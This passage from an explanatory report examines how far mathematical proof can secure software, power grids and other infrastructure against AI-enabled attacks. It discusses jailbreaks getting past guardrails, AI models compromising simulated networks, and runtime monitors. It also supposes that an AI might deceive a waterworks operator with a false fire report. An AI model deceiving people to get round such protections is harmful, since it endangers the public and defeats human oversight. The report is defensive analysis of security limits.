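Without a limit on time and memory, the argument fails. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unresolved when he wrote in November 2026, is that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true but does not follow from the axioms mathematicians use, the program never opens the safe, but there is no proof of this from those axioms. The completeness theorem would still imply that there is a structure that satisfies the axioms and in which the safe opens, but only after a "number" of steps larger than every ordinary number, which no real computer reaches.

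An attacker may be unable to exploit even a genuine violation. A bank's computer accepts a payment order if it carries a digital signature, a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce. Some string will pass, so a stranger could guess it by luck, and nobody can prove otherwise. By Tegmark and Omohundro's reasoning, the bank has a flaw that a powerful AI may well find. But if the string has 256 binary digits, an attacker who tries a trillion strings a second will almost certainly not find it before the sun burns out, unless there is a shortcut. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for the signatures in use. Cryptographers therefore prove the weaker but more useful claim that forging a signature is hard if a certain mathematical problem is hard.

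Most importantly, the theorem applies to a description of a machine, and the physical machine may behave differently. Real memory chips lose bits, and real processors leak information through their timing and power use. If the description omits these faults, a proof about it can't rule out attacks that exploit them. The lack of a proof doesn't show that the physical machine is vulnerable either, because the description may allow attacks that nobody could carry out. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that a defender is better off with a proof that a system is secure than with a belief that it is, but their theorem doesn't show that a system without a proof will be breached or that a proof will prevent a breach.

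### What do the 2026 limits on guardrails establish?

Two results published in 2026 appear to rule out gatekeepers. Pérez-Acle proves that if programs may run for any length of time, any finite rulebook that certifies every program that never performs a forbidden action also certifies an unsafe one. Monitoring can catch a program when it misbehaves, but can't establish that it never will. For two other rules, that a program keeps a secret and that it eventually answers every request, no method can reliably confirm either compliance or violation.

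In June, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev and said it supports moving AI security to continuous monitoring and updating. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reported the proof as a permanent limit on the security of guardrails, the filters and rules that stop a chatbot from answering dangerous requests. Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that for every checker there is a true statement it can't confirm, whatever proof anyone offers. The paper gives one version for prompts of unlimited length and another for the limited-length prompts that real systems accept.

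His proof adapts an argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. If the checker could confirm a statement of the form "no program of *n* bits or fewer prints this prompt" for a very large *n*, somebody could write a short program that searches through prompts and proofs until the checker accepts such a statement, and then prints that prompt. That program would have fewer than *n* bits, so the statement would be false. The checker therefore cannot confirm such statements, although some of them are true.

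Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompt will get past any set of guardrails. That goes further than the proof, in which the statement the checker can't confirm is about the length of the shortest program that prints the prompt. That length has no bearing on whether a filter blocks the prompt. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt is a finite rule, and no prompt can get past it. His conclusion is better supported by the tests he cites by Zou and colleagues, in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. His advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the rules is sensible for chatbots regardless of the theorem.

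Unlike a filter that looks for bad requests, a gatekeeper that insists on proof refuses any program whose safety it can't settle. The limits that Pérez-Acle proves then make it refuse some safe programs, but they don't make it admit dangerous ones. He acknowledges this, noting that a gatekeeper can work from a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, as long as it has some freedom over the cases in between. In his simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the trouble came from programs built to cause it, not from typical ones. Supporters of verification also argue that they don't need to verify arbitrary programs, since the AI can write a program with its proof in mind and try a different one if it can't find a proof.

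### How a tank with a perfect proof can overflow

The proof that the tank never overflows is correct, but it depends on all three facts in the world model, and the tank can overflow if any of them is false. If the tank has no lid, rain can raise the level while the pump is off. A contractor might fit a stronger pump that adds 8 cm a minute and takes the water from 95 cm to 103 cm. The sensor might jam at 60 cm, and the program would keep pumping.

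The specification can fail too. The town's requirement would be fairly good if it added a lower limit for the water and a rule against switching the pump too often. A requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice is much harder to write down. People usually fall back on a proxy, something measurable that correlates with harm in ordinary cases. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can stop matching the real aim once a capable AI optimises for it. But they point out that a requirement is sometimes easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers can define a collision, for example, even though nobody can define exactly what counts as recognising a pedestrian in a camera image.

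Attackers can also exploit the physical properties of the hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that formally verified systems have already been broken into this way. In some memory chips, for instance, repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in the row beside it, and a proof that assumes memory stores values perfectly does not cover this. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a backdoor made of one extra component hidden in a chip. Each time a rare instruction runs, the component gains a little charge, and once it is full it gives the attacker control. They propose protecting the factories and supply chains, and building chips that erase their secret keys when somebody tampers with them. They acknowledge that an attacker could trigger that erasure on purpose to disable the machine.

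The staff of the waterworks can bypass the protection the proof provides without touching the program. An AI could telephone an operator with a convincing false report of a fire, and the operator might then open the hand valve. Tegmark and Omohundro would take dangerous decisions away from small groups and put the rules into hardware. But the rules will sometimes need changing, and the people who vote on the change can also be wrong or deceived. A vote of many people is harder to corrupt than one operator, but it is far from a mathematical guarantee.

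### When an assumption weakens

Most secure systems also rely on mathematical statements that nobody has proved. For example, lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist attack even by quantum computers, assumes that particular points in a lattice are hard to find. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Many of these methods use structured lattices, which follow a repeating pattern. The pattern makes keys smaller and calculations faster, but attackers may be able to exploit it.

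Suppose somebody found a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The time such an algorithm needs grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem, but far more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,024, for instance, 2<sup>*n*</sup> has 309 digits, while a typical quasi-polynomial, *n* to the power log₂ *n*, has 31. (These figures only illustrate the two kinds of growth and are not the cost of any actual attack.)

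Such a discovery might not break the systems in use. The American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on structured lattices, but the algorithm might not apply to the particular problems behind them, or might still take too long at the sizes they use. But engineers would have less reason to rely on these standards, because later researchers often improve an attack.

Proofs of security in this field have the form "anyone who breaks this system can also solve this lattice problem". If someone found a fast algorithm for the problem, every such proof would remain valid and a proof checker would still accept it, but it would no longer give any reason to think the system secure against the new attack. So the owner of a verified system has to know which assumptions it depends on and be able to replace a component when an assumption fails. That ability is also a risk, because anyone who gains control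 of the replacement process can install something worse.

### Can a proof reach beyond software?

In 2024, a writer who values verification in engineering published a detailed critique of the whole programme, arguing that its supporters promise far too much. His main objection is that people can prove things only about symbols, not about the world. Engineers preparing the Perseverance rover for its 2021 Mars landing used verification to rule out design errors in the landing computer, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20 percent of the risk, so even perfect software would leave the other 80 percent unchanged.

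Unlike the hazards on Mars, an attacker looks for weak points and will turn to the remaining 80 percent if the software is secure, so the benefit of hardening software could be smaller than 20 percent. But an AI in a distant data centre has to attack through software unless it finds people or robots to act for it, so software probably makes up far more than 20 percent of the risk from that kind of attack.

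The critic added that a model of the world is useless without measurements to start it from. Researchers at Google spent years mapping one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so nobody should expect proofs about how people will react to what an AI tells them. He granted that AI would help with writing proofs, as it since has, but doubted that it would help nearly as much with models and specifications, on which experts have already spent decades. He also asked how a buyer could tell, without continual physical inspection, that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

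Supporters reply that physicists already have the laws they need. The known theories of particles and gravity seem to cover everything at energies below about 10<sup>11</sup> electronvolts, and chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts. Engineers in each field also have working models and design rules that they could write in formal language. Sceptics answer that nobody derives even the freezing of water from the basic laws without using experimental results. Engineers use approximations that hold in one setting, and they build in large margins for whatever the approximations miss.

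Dalrymple and colleagues reply more ambitiously to the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would itself show that good models of the world are possible. This isn't convincing, because an attacker needs a model good enough for only one working plan, while the defender's model has to cover every plan. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets people examine those assumptions. They concede that a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, since that also depends on facts about human cells.

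Another sceptic distinguished proving that a program withstands attack from proving that it never harms anything else, a distinction that matters more for hardening than the points above. The first proof must show that the program behaves as intended whatever anyone sends to it, which is difficult, but the program and its inputs can be specified exactly. The second requires a model of every system the program could reach, because an innocent-looking series of requests might set off an unknown bug in an old database on the other side of the world. A bank that wants to keep intruders out mostly needs the first kind of proof, while a gatekeeper for a general-purpose AI needs the second.

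Critics and supporters largely agree about software of that limited kind. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, dismisses proofs about biology as wildly beyond present science, but broadly welcomes the use of AI to build verified software. The speaker objects to people offering such software as a substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks that if they want developers to build it instead of generally capable AI, they will lose to competitors who build generally capable AI anyway.

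## How far has software been secured by proof?

Engineers proved useful programs correct long before AI could help them, and professional attackers tried and failed to break some of those programs. Few companies proved their own software correct, because each proof took years of work by people with rare skills. AI has now cut that work sharply, but it has also greatly reduced the effort an attack takes.

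### What one proved kernel cost

The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system and has full control of the machine. The kernel stops one program from reading or overwriting another's memory, so a flaw in it can expose everything else. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that seL4's developers spent two person-years designing and writing about 10,000 lines of C code. The proof took about 20 more person-years, 11 to prove the code correct and nine to improve the proof tools. It is some 480,000 lines long, or about 48 lines for every line of code.

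The team proved that the kernel meets its specification in every case and enforces its rules about what each program may use. They also proved that it can be configured to prevent two programs from passing information to each other. The kernel is still fast, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a standard message between programs, against 206 for an unverified competitor.

CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), took only three person-years. Fisher and colleagues think this is partly because its specification is short. A compiler is correct if the translated program behaves as the source code requires, whereas nobody can specify a correct kernel in a few lines. Later, a researcher tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. CompCert had a few, all in an unverified part or in its model of the hardware. Six processor-years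 of testing found no wrong translations by the verified part.

### Attackers with the source code

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested verified software against attack in its high-assurance cyber-military systems programme, HACMS. The programme first gave a red team of professional attackers six weeks with several ordinary vehicles, their documents and their source code. The team found serious flaws in every vehicle. It could take over a small quadcopter drone in flight by cutting off the operator, crashing the operator's computer and sending its own commands.

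The researchers then rebuilt the drone's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the drone makes no memory errors, that it drops any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives. The red team again had six weeks and all the source code, but failed to disrupt the drone by wireless attack.

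The next, harsher test included a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. On each aircraft, seL4 divided one computer into two partitions. One held the verified code that communicated with the ground, and the other held ordinary Linux, with a camera program on the drone. The researchers gave the red team administrator access to the Linux partition, as if an attack on it had already succeeded. After six weeks, the team had not broken in remotely, escaped from the partition or disrupted the flight of either aircraft. When it attacked from the Linux partition during a drone flight, it destroyed the camera program, but the drone kept flying.

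This is still the strongest published evidence that proof can stop skilled attackers, but the rules excluded some attacks. The red team was not allowed to touch the vehicles, and the researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Radio jamming could still stop messages from arriving. The drone kept flying because it did not need its camera. In a similar attack, a bank that ran its payment program in the unverified partition would lose control of its payments, however well the kernel protected everything else.

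Fisher and colleagues concluded that later projects should write a program and its proof together, because existing code is much harder to verify, and should prove only the parts on which the security of the rest depends. Both practices save scarce expert labour. One estimate from 2006 put the number of experts in these methods at fewer than 5,000 worldwide.

### From small exercises to a whole kernel

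In late 2025, AI could already write programs and prove them correct on small exercises. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, calls this "vericoding" when a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. His group's success rates were 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. An automatic solver fills in most of the proof in Dafny, while Lean usually requires the AI to write much more of it, which probably explains much of the gap. On the narrower task of proving a program correct when people supplied both the program and the specification, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

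Within a year of that talk, researchers were using AI to verify whole systems. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small operating system kernel used for teaching. They designed the overall method and many of the intermediate specifications, and Claude wrote the proofs.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | About 10,000 lines | 6,657 lines |
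| Proof | About 480,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Work on the proof and its tools | 20 person-years | 102 days |
| Did the authors write the code with a proof in mind? | Yes | No |
| Does the proof rule out leaks between programs? | Yes, if configured for it | Not yet |

If both researchers had worked full time for 102 days, their labour would come to a little over half a person-year, about one thirty-fifth of what seL4 took. This comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it should, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich are leading experts who could build on tools the seL4 team did not have, and they typed about three times as much text into their prompts as their paper contains. But their proof covers conditions that make kernels hard to get right, including eight processor cores working at once and a power failure at any moment.

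One of their theorems shows that when a user types the command `echo hello world`, the machine can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. A machine that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, so the researchers recommend running the system to check that it prints something. The researchers also found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official mathematical description of the processor. The bug in the description is more worrying for verification because the proof relies on that description.

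### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem cover far more software than xv6 but establish much less about each piece. They start from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on widely used open-source code. Claude turned existing tests into specifications and tried to prove that no input could make a test fail.

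Besides crashes and memory errors, the proofs rule out failed assertions (an assertion is a check that a programmer has written into the code) for every input under 64 megabytes. They cover 239 entry points in all, EconoTimes reports, but they have limits:

- A proof covers only the parts of a library that its test program uses.
- It applies to programs that do one thing at a time, without parallel threads.
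- It applies to code compiled for RISC-V processors, running on a model of Linux. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which run different instructions.
- It does not show that the answers are right.

Claude could sometimes prove more when someone had already written down what a program should do. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a proof that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard. According to the report, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library many programs use to read structured text files.

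Researchers have begun to extend this work beyond RISC-V. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what Leip believes is the first published proof to cover the whole run of an x86 program on Linux. Like the proofs for xv6 and the 123 libraries, it applies to the compiled program, so a compiler bug can't undermine it.

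*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the proofs for the 123 libraries at about 180 million lines, more than a hundred times as many as for xv6. The two results are not entirely independent evidence, since Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's study.

### Fermat's Last Theorem as a test of scale

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long and relies on a great deal of other mathematics. In 2024, mathematicians set out to write the proof in a form that a computer could check, which they expected to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) reported that Claude had done this in 11 days, largely by itself.

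The finished proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of copies of Claude worked on it in parallel and produced about six billion tokens, or word fragments. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating. They succeeded after the researcher in charge moved them to a platform that tracked which theorems depended on which, so that each copy could see what to prove next.

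Large programs also have many interdependent parts, so the result suggests that the length of a proof alone need no longer stop anyone from verifying them. But Fermat's theorem has a one-line specification that everybody accepts, which makes it more like CompCert than seL4. Much important software has no such specification, and Tolmach and Klaus argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models as proofs become easier to produce.

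All three projects used general-purpose models, including an internal research model for Fermat's theorem. None used the kind of narrow prover that Dalrymple and colleagues suggested as a safer choice, one that knows nothing about people. So in practice, people who harden software with AI rely on the proof checker and the containment around the model, and hardly at all on the model's ignorance of people.

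### How ARIA changed course

Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme, for which ARIA set aside £59 million, had to adjust to the same progress. Its first plan was to show that AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. ARIA intended to give £18 million to a non-profit that would adapt AI models for this purpose.

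ARIA cancelled that award in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary models would soon acquire many of the abilities he had planned to pay for, and that he would probably choose none of the applicants. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The proofs Claude wrote in 2026 suggest that Dalrymple's forecast was right.

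The £18 million went to open-source tools that let many AI agents write and check specifications, models and proofs. Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, wrote in the May 2026 version of Dalrymple's programme thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme's new aim was to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple said it was practical to work on software first because engineers learn much faster there whether something works. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between critical systems.

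This change moved the programme from prevention to protection, the part of hardening to which Yudkowsky's objection applies most strongly. ARIA had become less confident that agreement would come in time, so it funded work that did not require agreement. It did not conclude that prevention was unnecessary.

ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a red team attacks each system. This repeats the design of HACMS. ARIA has named the founder of HACMS, Kathleen Fisher, as its next chief executive. ARIA's programme ends in 2027. The thesis lists as an open question whether to assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

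### What the attackers can do now

AI has improved at cyberattacks at least as fast. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

Eight months later, OpenAI's models beat a much harder network called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed attempts, and an unrelated technical problem stopped a twelfth. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according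 to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

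AISI's introduction to the result mentions stronger controls but no verified components. Ordinary company networks contain few verified components, so Zero Energy most likely measured how well conventional defences hold up against AI. The result gives no reason to think that a proof failed, and it doesn't show that a proof would have helped, because an attacker who gets in with a stolen password or through a careless setting doesn't have to break the verified code. A better test would have the same models attack the HACMS helicopter or one of ARIA's new components. The HACMS red team was human and had six weeks, so its failure is weak evidence of what thousands of copies of a newer model, running continuously, would find.

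A small experiment comes closer to that test. *Who watches the watchers* describes how kirancodes had Claude look for bugs in a file-compression library whose code had been proved correct in Lean. He first removed the theorems and documentation, fearing that Claude would give up if they revealed that the code was verified. Overnight, Claude ran 16 fuzz-testing programs against six parts of the library. After 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the library's own code (jmason, 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). It did find two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered, including one in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program depends on. Fuzz testing is a crude form of attack, but as with CompCert, the flaws turned up in the surrounding software and not in the proved code.

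### What remains unproved

AI has weakened the old advice against verifying existing code, since nobody wrote xv6 or the 123 libraries with these proofs in mind. But xv6 is tiny compared with the Linux kernel, which has about 40 million lines. At the xv6 rate of 240 lines of proof for each line of code, a full proof of Linux would need nearly 10 billion lines, more than fifty times as many as Claude wrote for all the libraries together. Engineers could instead follow the other lesson from HACMS and put old software in a partition under a small verified kernel. This protects the rest of the machine but leaves the old software as vulnerable as before.

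Some old code cannot be verified yet. Proving anything about a program requires an exact mathematical account of its programming language, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that older languages, such as the still widespread COBOL, may lack one. Code also changes after it has been proved, so the volunteer effort described in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* runs its verification tools automatically when each change is tested. This effort is reportedly the largest known for any software library, but its proofs cover only some kinds of error. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, which describes the company's work on its own blockchain, warns that a proof about a design can miss bugs when the actual program departs from that design.

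Configuration is a separate weakness. The HACMS drone acts on any valid message sent with the right credentials, even stolen ones. The seL4 kernel separates two programs only if an engineer has configured it to. In a company, thousands of such settings determine who can open which file and which computers can reach one another. People could write specifications for these too, such as "only payroll staff can read the salary database", and have software check the settings against them. They would still have to decide who counts as payroll staff and update the list when someone leaves.

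Finally, the owners of a system have to install the verified software. Fisher and colleagues found that verified programs often had fewer features than competing programs and ran a little slower. Code compiled with CompCert ran 12 percent slower than code from a standard compiler at a common setting. AI may narrow that gap. Verifying programs that people already use avoids it, and Tegmark's group is trying this with the messaging app Signal.

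Even a free repair can take a long time to reach users. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without telling Anthropic. But many of these projects depend on a few volunteers, who have to understand each report, test the change and release a new version. Every company that uses the software then has to install that version. Fisher and colleagues suggest that software makers would have much more reason to pay for verification if they were liable for the damage their bugs cause.

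## Can proof secure power grids and other physical systems?

Proving a power grid secure can mean proving that the program controlling the grid keeps it stable when demand jumps or a power station fails, or proving that no intruder can get into the grid's computers. Neither proof guarantees the other property. An intruder who had stolen the operator's password could still give orders to a controller proven to keep the grid stable, and a controller could still cause a blackout in windy weather even if no intruder could enter its network.

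### Keeping the frequency within half a hertz

Grid current alternates at 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. When customers draw more power than power stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls; it rises when customers draw less. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) write in *Power System CBFs* that a deviation of more than 0.5 hertz (Hz) can make protective equipment disconnect parts of the grid, and that in severe cases this spreads into a general blackout. They say engineers check controllers almost entirely by simulating a handful of emergencies. This leaves out every emergency nobody thought of, and the margin for error is shrinking as wind and solar power replace heavy spinning generators, whose inertia slows changes in frequency.

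In a much simplified grid, let *x* be the deviation from the normal frequency, in hertz. Every few seconds the controller makes a correction, and the new deviation is

next *x* = 0.4*x* + *d*.

The controller has removed 60 percent of the old deviation, and *d* is the disturbance that customers and power stations have caused in the meantime. Suppose |*x*| is at most 0.5 now and |*d*| never exceeds 0.3. Then the next |*x*| is at most 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.5. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the frequency always stays in the band, whatever order the disturbances come in.

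The band from −0.5 to 0.5 is a safe set, and the grid never leaves it once inside. For systems with many variables, engineers use a barrier function to prove that a system stays in its safe set. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, describe it as a function that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones and keeps them apart as the system moves. In the example, |*x*| works as a barrier function because it is at most 0.5 at the start and above 0.5 in every unsafe state, and no step can take it across 0.5.

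A Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls at every step, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. It certifies that a system is stable, meaning that the system settles down again after a shock. Here *x*² works, since without a disturbance its next value is 0.16*x*². Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, built a condition of this kind into the training of a neural network that makes wind turbines support the frequency of a small grid.

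Stability doesn't guarantee safety. A single shock of 0.6 Hz takes *x* from 0 to 0.6, and the controller brings it back to 0.24 and then 0.096. The grid is stable, but *x* has left the band, and by then the protective equipment may have cut off part of the city.

Both kinds of certificate are hard to find but much easier to check, so an untrusted AI can search for them, as it can for proofs about software. In the 2026 thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann concedes that it may be infeasible to prove by conventional means that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She suggests training a second neural network to serve as the certificate and having a small trusted program check it.

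### When an attacker chooses the disturbance

Suppose an attacker takes over enough electric-car chargers and air conditioners to switch a load worth 0.4 Hz. If *x* is already 0.5, the next value is 0.6. Even if the grid starts in perfect balance, two such disturbances in a row take *x* to 0.4 and then 0.56. The proof was correct, but it assumed that |*d*| would never exceed 0.3, and the attack violates that assumption. Engineers can base such a limit on the largest power station that might fail without warning, but an attacker can deliberately exceed it.

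The utility could install a stronger controller. If the controller leaves a fraction *a* of the old deviation, the band holds for disturbances up to 0.5 × (1 − *a*). To withstand 0.4, it must leave only a fifth of the deviation instead of two fifths, so the utility would have to pay for more batteries or power stations that can respond within seconds. Even a perfect controller, with *a* equal to 0, withstands no more than 0.5, because a larger disturbance pushes the frequency out of the band before a controller of this kind can react.

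A utility that wants its proof to hold against attackers therefore also has to limit how much load they can switch at once. This is again a computer security problem, and customers own much of the equipment that would need securing.

### A controller that nobody has to trust

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) puts the cost of balancing Britain's power grid at £7 billion over 2022/3, so even a slightly better controller could save a great deal of money. But the best controller may be a neural network that nobody can verify, and Dalrymple argues in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that "probably safe" isn't good enough for an energy grid.

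The standard way around this is to combine three programs. A main controller, which may be a neural network, proposes each action. A runtime monitor checks the action before it takes effect, and a simple backup controller takes over if the check fails. Engineers then only have to prove properties of the monitor and the backup.

In the example, let the backup be the controller that leaves 0.4*x*. The main controller usually leaves 0.7*x*, because gentler corrections use less expensive reserve power. Before each action the monitor works out the worst case:

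- At *x* = 0.2, the main controller's action could lead to at most 0.14 + 0.3 = 0.44, so the monitor lets it through.
- At *x* = 0.4, it could lead to 0.28 + 0.3 = 0.58, so the monitor hands over to the backup, which can reach at most 0.16 + 0.3 = 0.46.

The grid uses the cheaper controller most of the time and the proved one when safety requires it. In a gentler version by Albustami and colleagues, a filter changes the main controller's command only as much as needed to keep the system safe. At *x* = 0.4, their method would make the controller leave 0.2 Hz, which is just enough, instead of 0.28.

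A monitor can also check for signs that the assumptions have failed. Suppose the backup is in control, *x* was 0.2, and the next reading is 0.48. The disturbance must have been 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.4, more than the proof allows. The frequency is still in the band, but another disturbance of that size would take *x* to about 0.59, outside the band. The operators have one step to act, perhaps by cutting power to some customers to keep the rest supplied.

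All of this depends on accurate measurements. If an intruder makes the sensor report a deviation of 0.1 when the true deviation is 0.45, the monitor calculates a worst case of 0.37 and approves an action that could raise the deviation to about 0.62.

### What has a certificate so far

Researchers measure the size of a grid by its number of buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The results for the largest grids are very different from the most detailed results.

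| Work | Model | Guarantee | What the guarantee leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albustami and colleagues | Standard test grid with 39 buses | Safety limits hold despite bounded forecast errors | Sudden changes, and equipment that reaches its own limits |
| Kamal and colleagues | Four variables, standing for a diesel and wind grid with 33 nodes | Deviations die out | The frequency band, and the full grid |
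| Alavi and colleagues | 13,659 buses, with one variable each | A controller keeps every variable below a limit | Disturbances, and most of the physics of a grid |

Albustami and colleagues keep the equations that link voltages across the network, which simpler models drop. They verify the grid and its safety filter together using reachability analysis, which tracks the whole range of possible states. In the example, if *x* starts anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, the range grows to ±0.34, then ±0.436, then about ±0.474, and never passes ±0.5. For a real network, this range is a shape in a great many dimensions. Earlier work had handled networks of up to 30 buses, but without a safety filter running.

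The guarantee assumes that disturbances change smoothly, which is reasonable for ordinary demand and weather. An attacker can break that assumption by instantly disconnecting a load of any size. The guarantee also excludes moments when equipment reaches its limit or switches mode, which are probably most common when a grid is in trouble.

Kamal and colleagues trained their network to imitate near-optimal responses that kept the frequency within limits, but they proved only that the simplified system is stable. In simulations of the full 33-node grid, the frequency stayed "close to" the limits, but not necessarily within them, when several machines worked together.

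Alavi and colleagues computed the result for 13,659 buses in about 13 minutes. They relied on monotonicity, which means that raising any variable now can never lower a variable later. The highest corner of a block of states therefore gives the worst case for the entire block. Their method needed 13,666 simulator queries, while one rival method would have needed so many that the number has over 4,000 digits.

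But their model is a network of simple oscillators with the wiring of a large grid, and it has a control at every bus, which no real grid has. A state is unsafe in the model only if a variable is too high, although a real grid also fails if its frequency or voltage drops too low. The grid model also leaves out disturbances. Their model of a motorway with 1,000 sections includes them, and its certificate covers every inflow of cars up to a set limit, so the method may be able to handle disturbances in a grid too, although they have not tried this.

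Other researchers still have to compromise because rigorous checks take so much computation. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) describes rigorous checks for small systems but only empirical ones for medium-sized systems, and argues that if both succeed, the guarantee almost certainly holds for the medium-sized systems too. An engineer might accept that for ordinary faults, but it is much less reassuring against an attacker who is looking for a case where the guarantee fails.

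These researchers can certify a fairly detailed model of a few dozen buses or a very simple model of thousands. None of their certificates covers a grid that supplies customers.

### The verified firewall

Keeping intruders out of the grid's computers is closer to what proof already does well. Power grids, water systems, radar and air traffic control used to send their signals over dedicated wires, and many of these links now run over the internet. Dalrymple therefore proposed a formally verified firewall to secure them, as ARIA reported when it changed the programme's course. A firewall decides which messages may pass from one network to another. A specification for the one at a pumping station might read: *no message reaches the pump controller unless the control room sent it and nobody has altered it on the way.*

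This requirement is about messages, so nobody has to model water, weather or demand. A firewall is also fairly easy to add to an old system. Much of the software in power stations is decades old, and operators can rarely shut a station down to replace it, but they can put a firewall in front of it. *Formally verified ZTA requirements for OT/ICS environments with Isabelle/HOL*, by Nemouchi, Etigowni and colleagues, provides some earlier work to build on. It applies a proof assistant to "zero trust" requirements for industrial networks, under which a device checks every request, even one from inside its own network.

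In May 2026, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme opened a £20 million call for verified security software, with £2.5 to £3.5 million for each of three to six teams. The call covers components that protect the edges of critical networks, though none of its six detailed examples is exactly the kind of firewall Dalrymple described. The closest is a program to manage WireGuard, a widely used system for encrypted links over the internet. The program would guarantee that a device can find and reach only the machines the owner's policy allows, even after someone has changed a key or withdrawn a device's permission.

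ARIA planned to choose the first teams by the end of July and start work on 1 September, so the first eight-week sprint would have ended in late October. The funding exists, but as of early December 2026 ARIA does not appear to have named a team building the firewall or announced a finished one, so the firewall should count as a plan.

The call also limits its claims for such software to attacks that work purely by sending data to a computer. It excludes attacks that rely on incorrect settings, tampering in the supply chain, physical signals that leak from a machine, or deceiving people. The attacks it covers account for an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost.

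### What happened to the water systems

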